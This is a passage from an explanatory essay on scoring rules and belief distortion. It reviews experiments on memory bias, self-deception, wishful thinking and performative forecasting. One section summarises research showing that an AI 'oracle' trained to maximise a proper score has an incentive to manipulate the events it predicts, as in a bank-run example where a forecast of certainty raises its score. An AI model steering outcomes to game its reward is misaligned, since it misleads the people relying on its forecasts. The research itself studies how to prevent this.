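Foreseeing that memory will mislead you and correcting for it later are separate abilities. Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, tested both with 370 people. Each person listed nine classes they had taken, four or five of which had gone well and the rest badly, and then discussed three of them with a chatbot. Some people were randomly assigned to discuss only successes and others only failures, and they knew how the topics had been selected. A week later, they estimated what share of the nine had gone well and could earn $2 for an answer close to the truth.

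Participants remembered 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the others. Those who had discussed successes estimated the share of successes at 61.8% on average, compared with 45.3% for those who had discussed failures. Among the classes they could name, the share of successes differed by 20.9 percentage points between the two groups, so their estimates followed their memories closely. The 16.5-point gap in their estimates is somewhat smaller, which would fit a slight correction, but it is also statistically consistent with no correction.

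To test foresight, Conlon let participants say which classes they would like to discuss and carried out a few of these choices. About 45% asked for successes and 10% for failures. Half of the participants had just heard that they would later be paid for accurate answers about the share of successes. This warning didn't change their choices, and only 3% of those who received it mentioned later memory or beliefs when explaining their choices. Many said they liked thinking about times they had done well.

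Repeated feedback doesn't necessarily correct people's memories. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied managers who competed repeatedly in the same high-stakes tournament and learned their ranking each time. The managers remembered their past results as better than they were, and those with more flattering memories also made more overconfident predictions.

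Charles Darwin seems to have had the foresight that Conlon's participants lacked. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote, he says that he immediately wrote down any fact that contradicted his results, because he had found that he was more likely to forget such facts than favourable ones.

### Saying something in order to believe it

A forecaster can also learn about herself from what she says. In *Self-deception as self-signalling*, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives a person's choices, including her choice of words, but she can't observe it directly. Stated belief is what she says. Experienced belief is what she infers from having said it, and it determines how she feels. Under a scoring rule, deep belief corresponds to p, stated belief to the report q, and experienced belief to the distorted belief p̂.

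One of them once heard a doctoral student, with little to show for about six years of work, say that she would finish her dissertation within a year. A friend laughed and said she never would, and she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have convinced herself by repeating the claim, or she may have known it was false but felt unable to say anything else.

They built an experiment around this kind of temptation. First, 85 Princeton students who knew no Korean classified 100 Korean characters as looking more male or more female. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of an earlier group. The students then saw the characters again in a new order. Before each one appeared, they guessed whether it would look male or female, and afterwards they classified it again. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification. A student who had guessed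 "male" and then saw a rather female character had to admit that her guess was wrong or decide that the character looked male after all.

Let p be her deep belief that the character is male, a her reward for a correct guess, c her reward for a correct classification, and w the weight she gives to feeling that she guessed right. Let m and f be the beliefs in "male" that she would experience after saying "male" and "female". In a simplified version of their model, a student who guessed "male" also classifies the character as male if

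c(2p − 1) + wa(m − f) > 0.

The first term is the classification reward she expects to gain. The second is the extra pleasure of hearing herself confirm the guess. Suppose all values of p are equally likely beforehand and wa = c. Then m − f is one half, and she says "male" whenever p is above 0.25.

The belief she experiences afterwards depends on whether she knows her own motive. If she takes her words at face value, she thinks she says "male" only when p is above one half, so she experiences a belief of 0.75 after saying it and 0.25 after saying "female". If she understands that she says "male" whenever p is above 0.25, she experiences 0.625 and 0.125. In this example she says the same things either way, but her experienced belief averages 0.625 if she is unaware of her motive and 0.5 if she is aware of it, so awareness again removes the gain in optimism.

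As the pleasure of good news grows relative to c, the student says "male" at lower values of p. Once wa reaches 2c, she says it every time. If she knows this about herself, saying "male" gives her no information, and her belief stays at 0.5. She still says it because saying "female" would convince her of the bad news. Doubling both a and c would not make her more candid, since only their ratio matters.

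The researchers varied that ratio by offering $40 bonuses to the three students with the most accurate classifications in one group, and to the three with the most accurate guesses in the other. Students competing on classifications changed an earlier answer to agree with their guess in 18.3% of trials and changed one to disagree with it in 11.7%. Among those competing on guesses, the figures were 23.4% and 8.6%. Honest classifications would not have hurt a student's chance of a bonus in either group, because classifying a character differently couldn't make a guess correct.

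Students with a moderate bias claimed to have guessed right 63% of the time, and became more confident in their classifications after confirming a guess. Students with a strong bias claimed to have guessed right 76% of the time, but confirming a guess didn't make them more confident. They also confirmed their guesses unusually quickly. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think the students couldn't believe a success rate of 76% on random guesses. The explanation fits their theory, but they inferred the students' awareness from the claimed success rate and didn't measure it separately.

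### Telling the agents apart

The table gives predictions for seven agents. A report is truthful if it matches the agent's belief, or her deep belief if she is signalling to herself. The truthfulness column applies to an agent who is risk-neutral and has no other stake. The hedging column applies to one who is risk-averse and has other money that depends on the event.

| Agent | Truthful report | Hedging | Inflated confidence | Larger prize for accuracy | Fuller explanation of the rule |
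|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the rule and corrects for forgetting | Yes | Yes | None on average | Keeps better records | No change |
| Understands the rule and foresees forgetting, but won't correct for it later | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she keeps records | Keeps better records, so confidence falls | No change |
| Understands the rule but doesn't know she forgets | Yes, but the belief is inflated | Yes, based on the inflated belief | Yes | May try harder to remember | No change |
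| Understands the rule but takes other people's silence at face value | Yes, but others can inflate the belief | Yes, but overlooks others' hedging | Yes, if others hide bad news | May check more sources | No change |
| Misunderstands the rule | Only if she trusts advice to be honest | Only if the protection is obvious | Depends on her memory | Little change | Helps if she follows it, harms if she misreads the payments |
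| Signals to herself and believes what she says | No | Unlikely, since a hedge admits doubt | Yes | More candid, if good news doesn't also become more valuable | Little change |
| Signals to herself and knows it | No | Unlikely, for the same reason | In words but not in feeling | As above | Little change |

An experimenter can't tell from a single report how sophisticated an agent is. A forecaster who remembers no warning and reports 2/3 may have corrected for her forgetting. Or she may be certain of rain but misread the payments and shade her report towards one half. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by asking her to report a known probability, which she should get wrong only if she misreads the payments.

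To find out whether people correct for forgetting, the experimenter should compare their average belief with how often the event happens. Counting how many people are overconfident isn't enough, because most people can be overconfident even when everyone corrects.

Before any warnings arrive, the experimenter can test the forecaster's foresight by offering to sell her a written record of them. With a prize of 1, the record is worth 0.083 to a forecaster who will correct for her forgetting, 0.125 to one who knows she will forget and fail to correct for it, and nothing to one who expects to remember everything. The experimenter could also ask her to forecast from a colleague's memory. If her belief is 2/3 when the colleague remembers no warning but 1 when she remembers none, she understands forgetting in other people but not in herself.

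Confidence ratings can help to distinguish the two agents who signal to themselves. After making a favourable statement, an agent who believes what she says should be more confident than one who knows her own motive. The experimenter would need to compare each person's ratings before and after the statement, because some people give high ratings to everything.

Raising the prize for accuracy is a weak test of whether people choose beliefs for comfort. Conlon points out that someone who never meant to deceive herself might also become more accurate when the prize is larger, by taking notes or trying harder to remember. A better test is to offer her the truth after she has formed her belief. She should prefer not to hear it if she chose the belief because it is pleasant, and she should welcome the correction if she arrived at the belief by accident.

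## Do people distort their beliefs in experiments, and do accuracy payments stop them?

An experimenter can detect wishful thinking by giving people the same evidence but randomly assigning them different outcomes to hope for. If their beliefs lean towards the outcomes they hope for, the hopes caused the lean. The experimenter can then raise the payment for accuracy and see whether the lean shrinks.

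Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind with 1,714 participants. They found wishful thinking about electric shocks and about losing money, but not about winning money. Larger accuracy bonuses reduced wishful thinking for only some participants, and only in the one task where working harder gave them better evidence.

### Patterns that might bring a shock

The first experiment used the striped patterns and electric shocks for which the researchers built their model. The experimenters wired one wrist of each of the 60 participants to a stimulator, set to a level that person rated as painful. Participants knew which stripe direction was dangerous. A dangerous pattern led to a shock one time in three, within eight seconds of the answer.

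Someone who wants to be safe may be quicker to see the safe pattern, which would make her right more often when the pattern is safe and less often when it is dangerous. The researchers therefore measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. They kept switching which direction was dangerous so that a habit of answering "left" could not produce a difference.

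The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. In the third, participants saw eight patterns in a row and judged which way the series tended to lean. In the fourth, they had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | What they feared | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
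|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | One brief pattern | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | One brief pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Eight patterns in a row | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Colour of most dots | Losing £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss frame | 300 | One brief pattern | Losing £0.50 | £1 | About 14 |
| 5, gain frame | 300 | One brief pattern | Missing a gain of £0.50 | £1 | About −5 |

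Across the first four experiments, participants identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. The size of the effect varied widely, and the researchers could not say exactly why. They suggest that the invitation to the shock experiment, which mentioned the shocks, may have attracted people who were unusually relaxed about them.

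Wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was harder to read. In the shock experiment, the effect was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest ones. Only the 8-point effect was statistically significant. Harder patterns also increased wishful thinking in the next three experiments.

Making the threat worse had much less effect on wishful thinking. When the possible loss in the second experiment rose from 10 pence to £5, average anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but wishful thinking rose by only about 2.7 points, which could have been due to chance.

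### What the bonuses did

In the second experiment, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with a bonus of 10 pence and 17.0 points with a bonus of £8. In the third, the bonus rose 200-fold, from 5 pence to £10, and wishful thinking again changed little. Allowing for sampling error, the estimates from the third experiment are consistent with a reduction of at most about 1.6 points out of 4.3.

With the larger bonus, the participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated more. Their accuracy hardly improved, though, because the pattern had already disappeared and extra effort couldn't help them see it better.

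The incentive to be accurate was also weaker than the size of the bonus suggests. After the shock experiment, the researchers paid for correct answers instead of confidence ratings. As with the zero-one rule, a change of belief then affects expected pay only if it changes the answer. Suppose a participant's evidence gives a 0.55 chance that the pattern is dangerous, and she answers "safe". Her chance of a £10 bonus falls by ten percentage points, which lowers its expected value by £1. But if only one of 32 high-bonus trials will be drawn to count, her expected loss before the draw is about 3 pence.

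Engelmann and colleagues put the cost of wishful thinking in the second experiment at about 87 pence. With £8 at stake, participants identified 60.3% of loss patterns, compared with 71.2% of patterns in rounds with no threat of loss. However, this estimate is based only on loss patterns, where wishful thinking reduces accuracy. It improves accuracy on safe patterns, and across both kinds participants were just 2.7 percentage points less accurate than in rounds without a threat, which implies a cost of about 22 pence.

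Effort could help more in the dot task, since anyone willing to count could find the answer. The larger bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points but did not significantly reduce wishful thinking among participants as a whole. The researchers then divided participants by whether they said afterwards that they had counted the dots.

| Counted the dots | Share of participants | Average time per answer | Effect of the larger bonus on wishful thinking |
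|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 3.1 seconds | No reduction |
| Sometimes | 38% | 6.0 seconds | Significant reduction |
| Always | 9% | 14.4 seconds | Little bias left to reduce |

Those who always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never did. This supports the idea that payments work by getting people to collect better evidence, which leaves less room for wishful thinking. A reduction in the whole group would have been stronger support, because participants chose whether to count, and people who count when the payment is high may differ in other ways.

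Engelmann and colleagues review other studies of accuracy payments, which had mixed results. They report that Florian Zimmermann found in 2020 that payments could reduce self-serving errors in recall. As in the dot task, effort can help here, because a person who tries harder may remember something she would otherwise have missed. Effort can't reveal the score of a future game, and when Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered football fans up to $50 for accuracy in 2012, the fans remained too optimistic about their own team. In 2008, Heather Lench and Peter Ditto found that payment had no effect on optimism about unpleasant life events.

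Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably make them better judges of how well they have learned or remembered something. *Reducing cheap talk?* distinguishes calibration, whether average confidence matches average performance, from resolution, whether confidence is higher for the items a person remembers. Across two experiments, paying for accurate judgments improved resolution slightly at best.

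### Losses and gains

The fifth experiment tested whether losses have a special effect. One group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a loss pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever a gain pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to end up with £8 and faced the same range of outcomes.

The loss group reported more anxiety and less excitement, and showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. The gain group was about 5 points more accurate on patterns that brought no gain, which looks like mild pessimism.

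Hedging might explain the pessimism, since a participant who answers "no gain" may collect the accuracy bonus when she misses the gain. Consistent with this, the effect was small and insignificant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. But the money was the same in both groups, so anyone who cared only about final earnings would have hedged equally in both. Hedging can explain the difference only if people notice the opportunity more easily when the outcomes are called gains. The hedge was also very small, because each gain was a small part of total earnings and only one trial counted for the bonus.

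### Farmers and bakers

Guy Mayraz had tested his theory of wishful thinking with gains. For *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011), he showed 145 Oxford students 12 charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. He randomly assigned some students to be "farmers", who earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price exceeded £4,000. The others were "bakers", who earned £1 for every £1,000 by which it fell short of £16,000. Everyone also received a bonus, calculated from their prediction and confidence level using a logarithmic scoring rule.

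Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers on average, with a standard error of £123. The difference was £635 for the six charts that students found most uncertain and £269 for the other six.

The difference between farmers and bakers was £298 when the maximum accuracy bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2 and £645 when it was £5. This increase could easily be due to chance. But the version of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that Mayraz worked out predicts that the bias at £5 would be a fifth of the bias at £1, and a joint test of the three bonus levels rejects that prediction (p = 0.014). The evidence is less decisive against a theory in which self-deception also takes mental effort, because such a theory predicts a smaller fall in bias. A moderate fall could have gone unnoticed with only 26 students in the £2 sessions and 44 in the £5 sessions.

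Under the scoring rule in this experiment, someone who comes to expect a higher price, but is no more certain about it, expects almost the same bonus as before. A larger bonus therefore raised the cost of a hopeful prediction without making the prediction more pleasant to hold, so the pleasure of expecting the bonus can't explain why the larger bonus failed here.

In *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to reproduce the result online with 181 people and found the opposite. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did. Compared with a neutral group, bakers predicted prices $189 higher and farmers $238 lower, so both groups' predictions shifted away from the prices that would have benefited them.

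The researchers had changed several things. They used 20 charts based on the share prices of agricultural firms, and they paid $10 for a prediction within $50 of the true price. This all-or-nothing prize rewards people for choosing the narrow range most likely to contain the true price, which may not include the average price they expect. It also gives risk-averse farmers a reason to predict a low price, because they are then more likely to win the prize when their harvest sells badly. Huseynov and colleagues found optimism only among farmers who tolerated risk, which would be consistent with risk-averse farmers lowering their predictions for this reason.

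There are two reasons to be careful with that explanation. The paper lists a participation fee and the accuracy prize but doesn't mention paying farmers or bakers their profits. If the profits were imaginary, participants had nothing to hedge and little to hope for. The statistical model behind the result on risk also includes a constant for each participant, although each participant had only one role, so it can't separate the effect of the role from differences between people. The simple comparison of farmers with bakers doesn't have this problem, and it casts doubt on how general Mayraz's finding is.

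In another experiment, the same team showed cattle producers videos of 18 bulls and asked them to predict the market prices as buyers or sellers. The producers were optimistic, but the bias disappeared when they also saw data on each bull's breeding value. As with the patterns, better evidence seems to have reduced optimism.

Coutts (2019), *Testing models of belief bias*, used the matching mechanism and deliberately exploited its potential to push beliefs in different directions. The 2015 version describes an experiment that varied both the prizes attached to events and the payments for accuracy. According to Engelmann and colleagues, Coutts found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. They add in the 2019 version of their paper that larger accuracy payments increased the bias. Someone who enjoys expecting the accuracy prize might respond this way, but one experiment is weak evidence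 for that motive, especially when the bias appeared in only one task.

### Confidence when money is at stake

Experiments on confidence test more cleanly whether people inflate their beliefs so that they can expect a higher payoff. Suppose a participant says which of two images has the stronger contrast and then states her confidence, and the matching mechanism draws its lottery chances evenly between 50% and 100%. If her honest confidence is 0.7, she expects a 79% chance of success, and if her confidence rises to 0.8, she expects 84%.

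| What success brings | Expected result at confidence 0.7 | Expected result at confidence 0.8 | Perceived improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning €1 | Gain of €0.79 | Gain of €0.84 | €0.05 |
| Avoiding a loss of €1 | Loss of €0.21 | Loss of €0.16 | €0.05 |

Greater confidence improves her prospects by the same amount in both cases, and the improvement grows with the stake. If she inflates her confidence to enjoy better prospects, she should do so whether she could make a gain or avoid a loss. If she dislikes losses more than she likes equal gains, she should inflate it more when she could avoid a loss.

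Lebreton, Langdon, Slieker and colleagues (2018), in *Two sides of the same coin*, varied gains and losses in experiments of this type. The prediction held for gains, as the prospect of winning money made people more overconfident. It failed for losses, because the prospect of losing money made people less overconfident, as the researchers explained to the NZ Herald. Since people tended to be overconfident to begin with, the threat of a loss brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Money also helped participants tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

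A wish for better prospects therefore can't explain both results alone. People might savour possible gains but brace themselves for possible losses, and the two motives together would produce this pattern. The prospect of a reward might instead change a person's physical state, and she might mistake the resulting feeling for confidence in her answer. In that case, she wouldn't be choosing her belief. The stakes in these experiments were modest. According to Australia Science's *Money can influence overconfidence in decision making*, the effect of much larger sums is still unknown.

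This result differs from that of the pattern experiments, where losses produced optimism and gains did not, perhaps because the losses had different causes. In the pattern experiments, the pattern that appeared determined whether a participant lost money, and her answer couldn't prevent the loss. In the confidence experiments, a participant lost money if she was wrong or misjudged how likely she was to be right. People may respond in opposite ways to the fear of a bad outcome they can't control and the fear of making a mistake.

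Later work suggests that money biases judgments more when people are judging their own decisions. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports four experiments in which money biased people's confidence in their own decisions substantially more than their beliefs about possibilities someone else had proposed. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, likewise found a smaller effect when people had made no choice. The perceived payoff doesn't explain this difference, because it depends on the rule and the belief, not on who made the choice. A better explanation would be that people give extra weight to evidence for their own answer when they stand to gain.

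### Did the beliefs change, or only the answers?

A participant might answer "safe" without believing it. The researchers checked several ways in which this could happen.

If a participant thinks that saying "safe" helps prevent the loss, she has a reason to say it whatever she saw. Engelmann and colleagues told participants repeatedly that their answers had no effect, and afterwards asked them what had determined the losses. The 81% who answered correctly showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking, and the rest showed 9.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the bias was about as large among those who answered correctly, an illusion of control can't explain it.

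Two results suggest that the bias was not just carelessness caused by fear. Carelessness can only lower accuracy, but participants did better on safe patterns than they did in rounds without any threat. The bias was also largest for patterns that were hard to recognise, whereas carelessness should do most harm when a dangerous pattern is easy to recognise, since that is when people are most frightened.

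Hedging would make the measured bias smaller, because it would lead participants to answer "loss pattern" and the Oxford farmers to predict low prices. In both studies people tended to give the opposite answers, so if some of them did hedge, their beliefs were more biased than their answers.

A harder problem is that a participant who has no idea what she saw has the same chance of the bonus with either answer, so she may as well choose the one she likes. Participants would then give more hopeful answers when the patterns were harder, and a larger bonus wouldn't change their answers. These are two of the main findings, and both could occur without any change in belief.

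The shock experiment provides some evidence against this explanation because it also paid participants for their confidence reports. Someone who was choosing at random should have stated a confidence of 50%, which implies the same belief in the correct answer whichever answer she gave. The 2019 version of the paper reports that accuracy was 4.1 points lower for dangerous patterns, and that participants' stated belief in the correct answer was 3.1 points lower. Most of the effect therefore remains in a measure that free choices between equally good answers shouldn't affect. On average, participants put the chance that they had seen a dangerous pattern at 48.6%. The true rate was 50%, and people who correctly allowed for their own bias would have averaged that.

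Mayraz worried about the same problem, since students who thought prices were unpredictable might have named a price they liked. If so, the least confident students should have been the most biased. But the difference between farmers and bakers was larger among the more confident students (£628) than among the less confident (£276), although the evidence for that contrast is weak (p = 0.07).

The online pattern experiments did not measure confidence, so we can't tell how much of their effect came from free choices. One of them found the largest effect, 16.5 points. That effect also appeared on the easier patterns, where fewer people would have been guessing, so free choices are unlikely to account for all of it.

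A 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people predict the outcomes they want more often than they should, but it found no wishful thinking in the confidence or probabilities they state. Seybert and Bloomfield similarly consider the earlier evidence for wishful thinking weak and controversial, but the evidence for wishful betting strong. People's hopes can therefore influence their bets and yes-or-no predictions without changing their probabilities.

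### Did the participants know?

When Mayraz asked the 145 Oxford students afterwards, 13 admitted that they had sometimes reported a higher or lower number than their best guess. They seem to have been deliberately hedging, which tends to hide wishful thinking. His main analysis leaves them out and covers only the 132 who said they had always given their best guess. Among those 132, the difference between farmers and bakers was £452, and including the other 13 reduces it to £390.

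Engelmann and colleagues found weak evidence that people know something about their own tendencies. Participants who agreed more with statements such as "I often start out expecting the worst" showed somewhat less wishful thinking, but the relationship was statistically significant only after the researchers left out people who had found the instructions difficult. People may also know that they tend to worry without noticing a bias in a particular answer.

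Participants' tendency towards wishful thinking was fairly stable. In the three online experiments that varied the bonus, participants' wishful thinking in half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half. In the shock experiment, 63% of participants showed some wishful thinking, and the rest showed none or leaned towards pessimism.

When the accuracy bonus rose from 5 pence to £10, participants slowed down and said they concentrated harder, but they remained about as biased as before. Anyone who was knowingly favouring the comforting answer could have stopped once the bonus rose. Participants therefore appear to have been trying to see what was there, without realising that fear was affecting what they saw.

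## What can a forecaster gain by influencing the event or other forecasters?

The volunteers who feared a loss in the pattern experiments could not change which pattern appeared, and the experimenters kept telling them so. A forecaster can influence the event she is forecasting if people act on her forecasts. Only her report affects the event, whereas in Greaves's cases the belief itself did, so she can profit without deceiving herself.

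### Reports that change the event

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether shops will run out of sugar, and shoppers stock up when she predicts a shortage. A report of q makes the probability of a shortage 0.3 + 0.5q. She knows this, and the quadratic rule pays her up to a dollar. Putting the new probability in place of her belief in the formula for the expected payoff gives

1 − (0.3 + 0.5q) + 2(0.3 + 0.5q)q − q² = 0.7 + 0.1q.

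| Report | Resulting probability | Loss because the event is uncertain | Loss from misreporting | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

A report of 0.6 is self-consistent, because the probability of a shortage is 0.6 when the forecaster reports 0.6. But she earns 4 cents more by reporting that a shortage is certain. That report is false, which lowers her payoff by 4 cents, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which raises her payoff by 8 cents.

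The same thing happens under other rules. Let f(q) be the probability that follows a report of q. Her expected payoff is the height at f(q) of the tangent to G at q, or G(q) + (f(q) − q)G′(q), and its derivative is

(f(q) − q)G″(q) + f′(q)G′(q).

At a self-consistent report, the first term is zero. The second term is her influence on the event, f′(q), multiplied by the stake the rule gives her in it, G′(q). Unless f′(q) or G′(q) is zero, she can do better by moving away from the honest report.

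A forecast is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper rule always makes an honest report the best one for such forecasts. They count a report as honest if it equals the event's probability once the report has had its effect. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an influence that makes this probability the only honest report but gives some other report a higher expected score. When the influence varies smoothly and at random, an honest report between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being the best one.

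They also limit how wrong the best report can be. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero shows that the report exceeds the resulting probability by f′(q)G′(q)/G″(q). Under the quadratic rule this is f′(q)(q − ½), so the error is at most half the slope of f. In the sugar example the limit is 0.25 and the error is 0.20. Under the logarithmic rule the forecaster would report 0.82 and produce a probability of 0.71, an error of 0.11.

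Oesterheld and colleagues consider AI systems as well as people. One proposal for using a very capable AI safely is to build an "oracle", which makes forecasts but pursues no goals of its own. Their results suggest that an oracle built to maximise a proper score would still have a reason to influence the world. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. The probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing one of them makes a run exactly that likely. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 has an expected score of 0.91. But given how readers respond in the example, a forecast of 1 makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected score of 0.946, the highest of any forecast.

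A fixed payment for one outcome has a large effect here, though it wouldn't change the report of a risk-neutral forecaster who had no influence on the event. If the newspaper added 5 cents whenever there was no run, the best forecast would drop to about 0.03, and the chance of a run would fall to about 8%.

To exploit her influence, the forecaster has to know that she has it. If she announces that a sugar shortage is certain and shoppers ignore her, the probability stays at 0.6 and she earns $0.60, instead of the $0.76 she would expect from reporting 0.6. Announcing certainty beats reporting 0.6 only if she is more than 80% sure that shoppers will respond. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, her best report is 0.65, which earns her about an eighth of a cent more than reporting 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f exactly and that the person paying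 for the forecast doesn't.

### Changing the rule or the training

With two possible outcomes, a suitable rule can make the best report as close to honest as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules for which G′ is an exponential function. If G′(q) = e^(50q), then G′/G″ is always 1/50, and the sugar forecaster reports 0.62 and produces a probability of 0.61. But a small misreport near two thirds lowers her expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with such a tight guarantee, the penalty for misreporting must vary enormously. With three or more outcomes, even these rules leave some error, which grows with the forecaster's influence.

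*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit whose expected fine rises with the distance between the report and the probability that would have held without a forecast. The sugar example, with an original probability of 0.6, fits one of Chan's models, in which the probability moves towards the report. If the expected fine is 50 cents times the squared distance, the forecaster's best report is 0.70. Multiplying the fine by ten lowers her best report to 0.61. However large the multiple, her best report stays above 0.60, because the fine shrinks with the square of the exaggeration while the gain from influence shrinks only in proportion to it.

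Chan proposes dropping the score, paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the audit. This works if the auditor can tell how far the report was from the truth, but such an auditor would have little need for the forecaster. Chan acknowledges this difficulty and adds that it is unclear how anyone would impose the audit's penalty on an algorithm.

In Chan's second model, confident forecasts make the event less predictable. Suppose a candidate would win an election with probability 0.8 if nobody published a forecast, but her supporters stay at home when victory looks certain. A report of 0.8 cuts her chance to 0.69. Only a report of 0.73 matches the chance it produces, but a forecaster paid by the quadratic rule would report 0.68, which leaves her with a 0.76 chance. Chan treats every report except 0.8 as manipulation, even the accurate report of 0.73, which Oesterheld and colleagues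 would call honest. Their standard seems better for readers who want to rely on the published number, though it lets a forecaster change the election and still count as honest.

A third approach is to stop the forecaster from taking her influence into account. Suppose someone repeatedly sets the sugar forecast to the probability that the previous forecast produced. A first forecast of 0.2 leads to a probability of 0.4, so the next forecast is 0.4. The ones after that are 0.5 and 0.55, and the sequence approaches 0.6, where the forecast matches the probability it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several ways of training AI systems lead to self-consistent forecasts like this, because each step treats the outcome as fixed. The incentive to manipulate therefore depends on how a system learns as well as on the scoring rule.

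Sometimes no self-consistent report exists. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the risk from 90% to 20%, so any prediction above 70% results in a 20% risk and any other results in a 90% risk. A forecaster who kept adjusting the prediction to match the resulting risk would cross the threshold endlessly. A prediction of exactly 70% maximises the score, earning 0.87 under the quadratic rule, but the patient gets no extra care.

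Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, recommend asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. The statement "90% without extra care, 20% with it" stays true whatever the hospital does, provided the forecast affects the patient only through the hospital's choice. They prove that ordinary proper scoring rules may still fail to elicit the correct pair of forecasts, and offer two remedies.

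One remedy is to charge the forecaster a penalty that estimates the squared gap between her forecast and the probability it produced, leaving out the part of the score that rewards predictability. In the sugar example, suppose the same forecast affects two towns, where shortages are independent and equally likely. The product of her errors in the two towns averages (q − f(q))², which is lowest at the honest report of 0.6. Two towns are needed because the average payment from one yes-or-no event can't include the square of its probability. The other remedy applies when the forecast guides a decision.

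### Predicting a die roll and then reporting it

Forecasters have the most complete influence when they decide which outcome is recorded, as participants could in *Honest Lies* (Hao and Houser, 2011). Participants first wrote down the probability of each face of a fair four-sided die and handed in their forecasts. The experimenter then gave them a die and left the room. They could roll it as often as they liked, but were supposed to report the first roll.

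A quadratic rule determined the forecasters' pay. Assigning 25% probability to each of the four faces earned $15.63 whatever came up. Assigning 40% to one face and 20% to each of the others earned $19 if the 40% face came up and $14 otherwise. Assigning 100% to one face earned $25 if it came up and nothing otherwise, so anyone willing to lie about the roll could guarantee $25 by reporting that face.

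Of the people who rolled in private, 95% gave no face more than a 50% chance, as did 69 of 70 people in a control group whose rolls the experimenter checked. The two groups' predictions were statistically indistinguishable, and about a third of each group gave all four faces equal chances.

Many of the same people then lied about the roll. Among the 52 people who rolled in private and whose predictions favoured some faces over others, 71% reported a result that gave them the highest available payment, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Hao and Houser estimate that 44% were truthful and that the rest cheated as much as their earlier predictions allowed. The cheats each gave up about $6, a quarter of the maximum payment, by making a plausible prediction first.

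This plan required no knowledge of other people and only a little about the rule, which participants had practised with examples, quizzes and a spreadsheet. They had also heard repeatedly that the roll would be private, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation, although some may not have decided to lie until they were alone with the die. Hao and Houser conclude that most people will pay to appear honest. Predicting 100% for one face of a fair die would have revealed the lie in advance. *Perceptions, intentions, and cheating* (Hao and Houser, 2017) reports a later experiment in which having to announce a possibly dishonest act could deter people from committing it. A forecaster whose exaggeration looked like an ordinary opinion would have less reason to be embarrassed.

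### Advice that steers a decision

The intensive care unit in the earlier example might ask an adviser for two probabilities of death, one with extra care and one without, then choose the option with the lower probability and score her on what happens to the patient. If she reports her true beliefs, 0.2 with extra care and 0.9 without, the patient receives extra care and her expected score is 0.84. If she reports 0.95 and 0.9 instead, the unit withholds extra care and her expected score is 0.91. Her false forecast for extra care is never tested because the patient doesn't receive it.

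Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. In their example, which Hudson retells, one action has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome and another has a 0.25 chance. A logarithmic rule scores the adviser's forecast for whichever action is taken. If she reports honestly, the first action is chosen and her expected score is −0.69. She can raise it to −0.56 by claiming that the first action has only a 0.2 chance, because the second action is then chosen and its outcome is easier to predict.

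An adviser can also gain by exaggerating the merits of the action she will be scored on. Suppose everyone knows that a standard operation succeeds 30% of the time, and she believes that a new one succeeds 20% of the time. If she predicts the standard operation honestly, her expected score under the quadratic rule is 0.79. If she says that the new one has a 31% chance of success, the hospital adopts it and her expected score is 0.83. Exaggerating lowers her expected score on the new operation by about 0.01, but she still gains because its outcome is easier to predict than the standard operation's.

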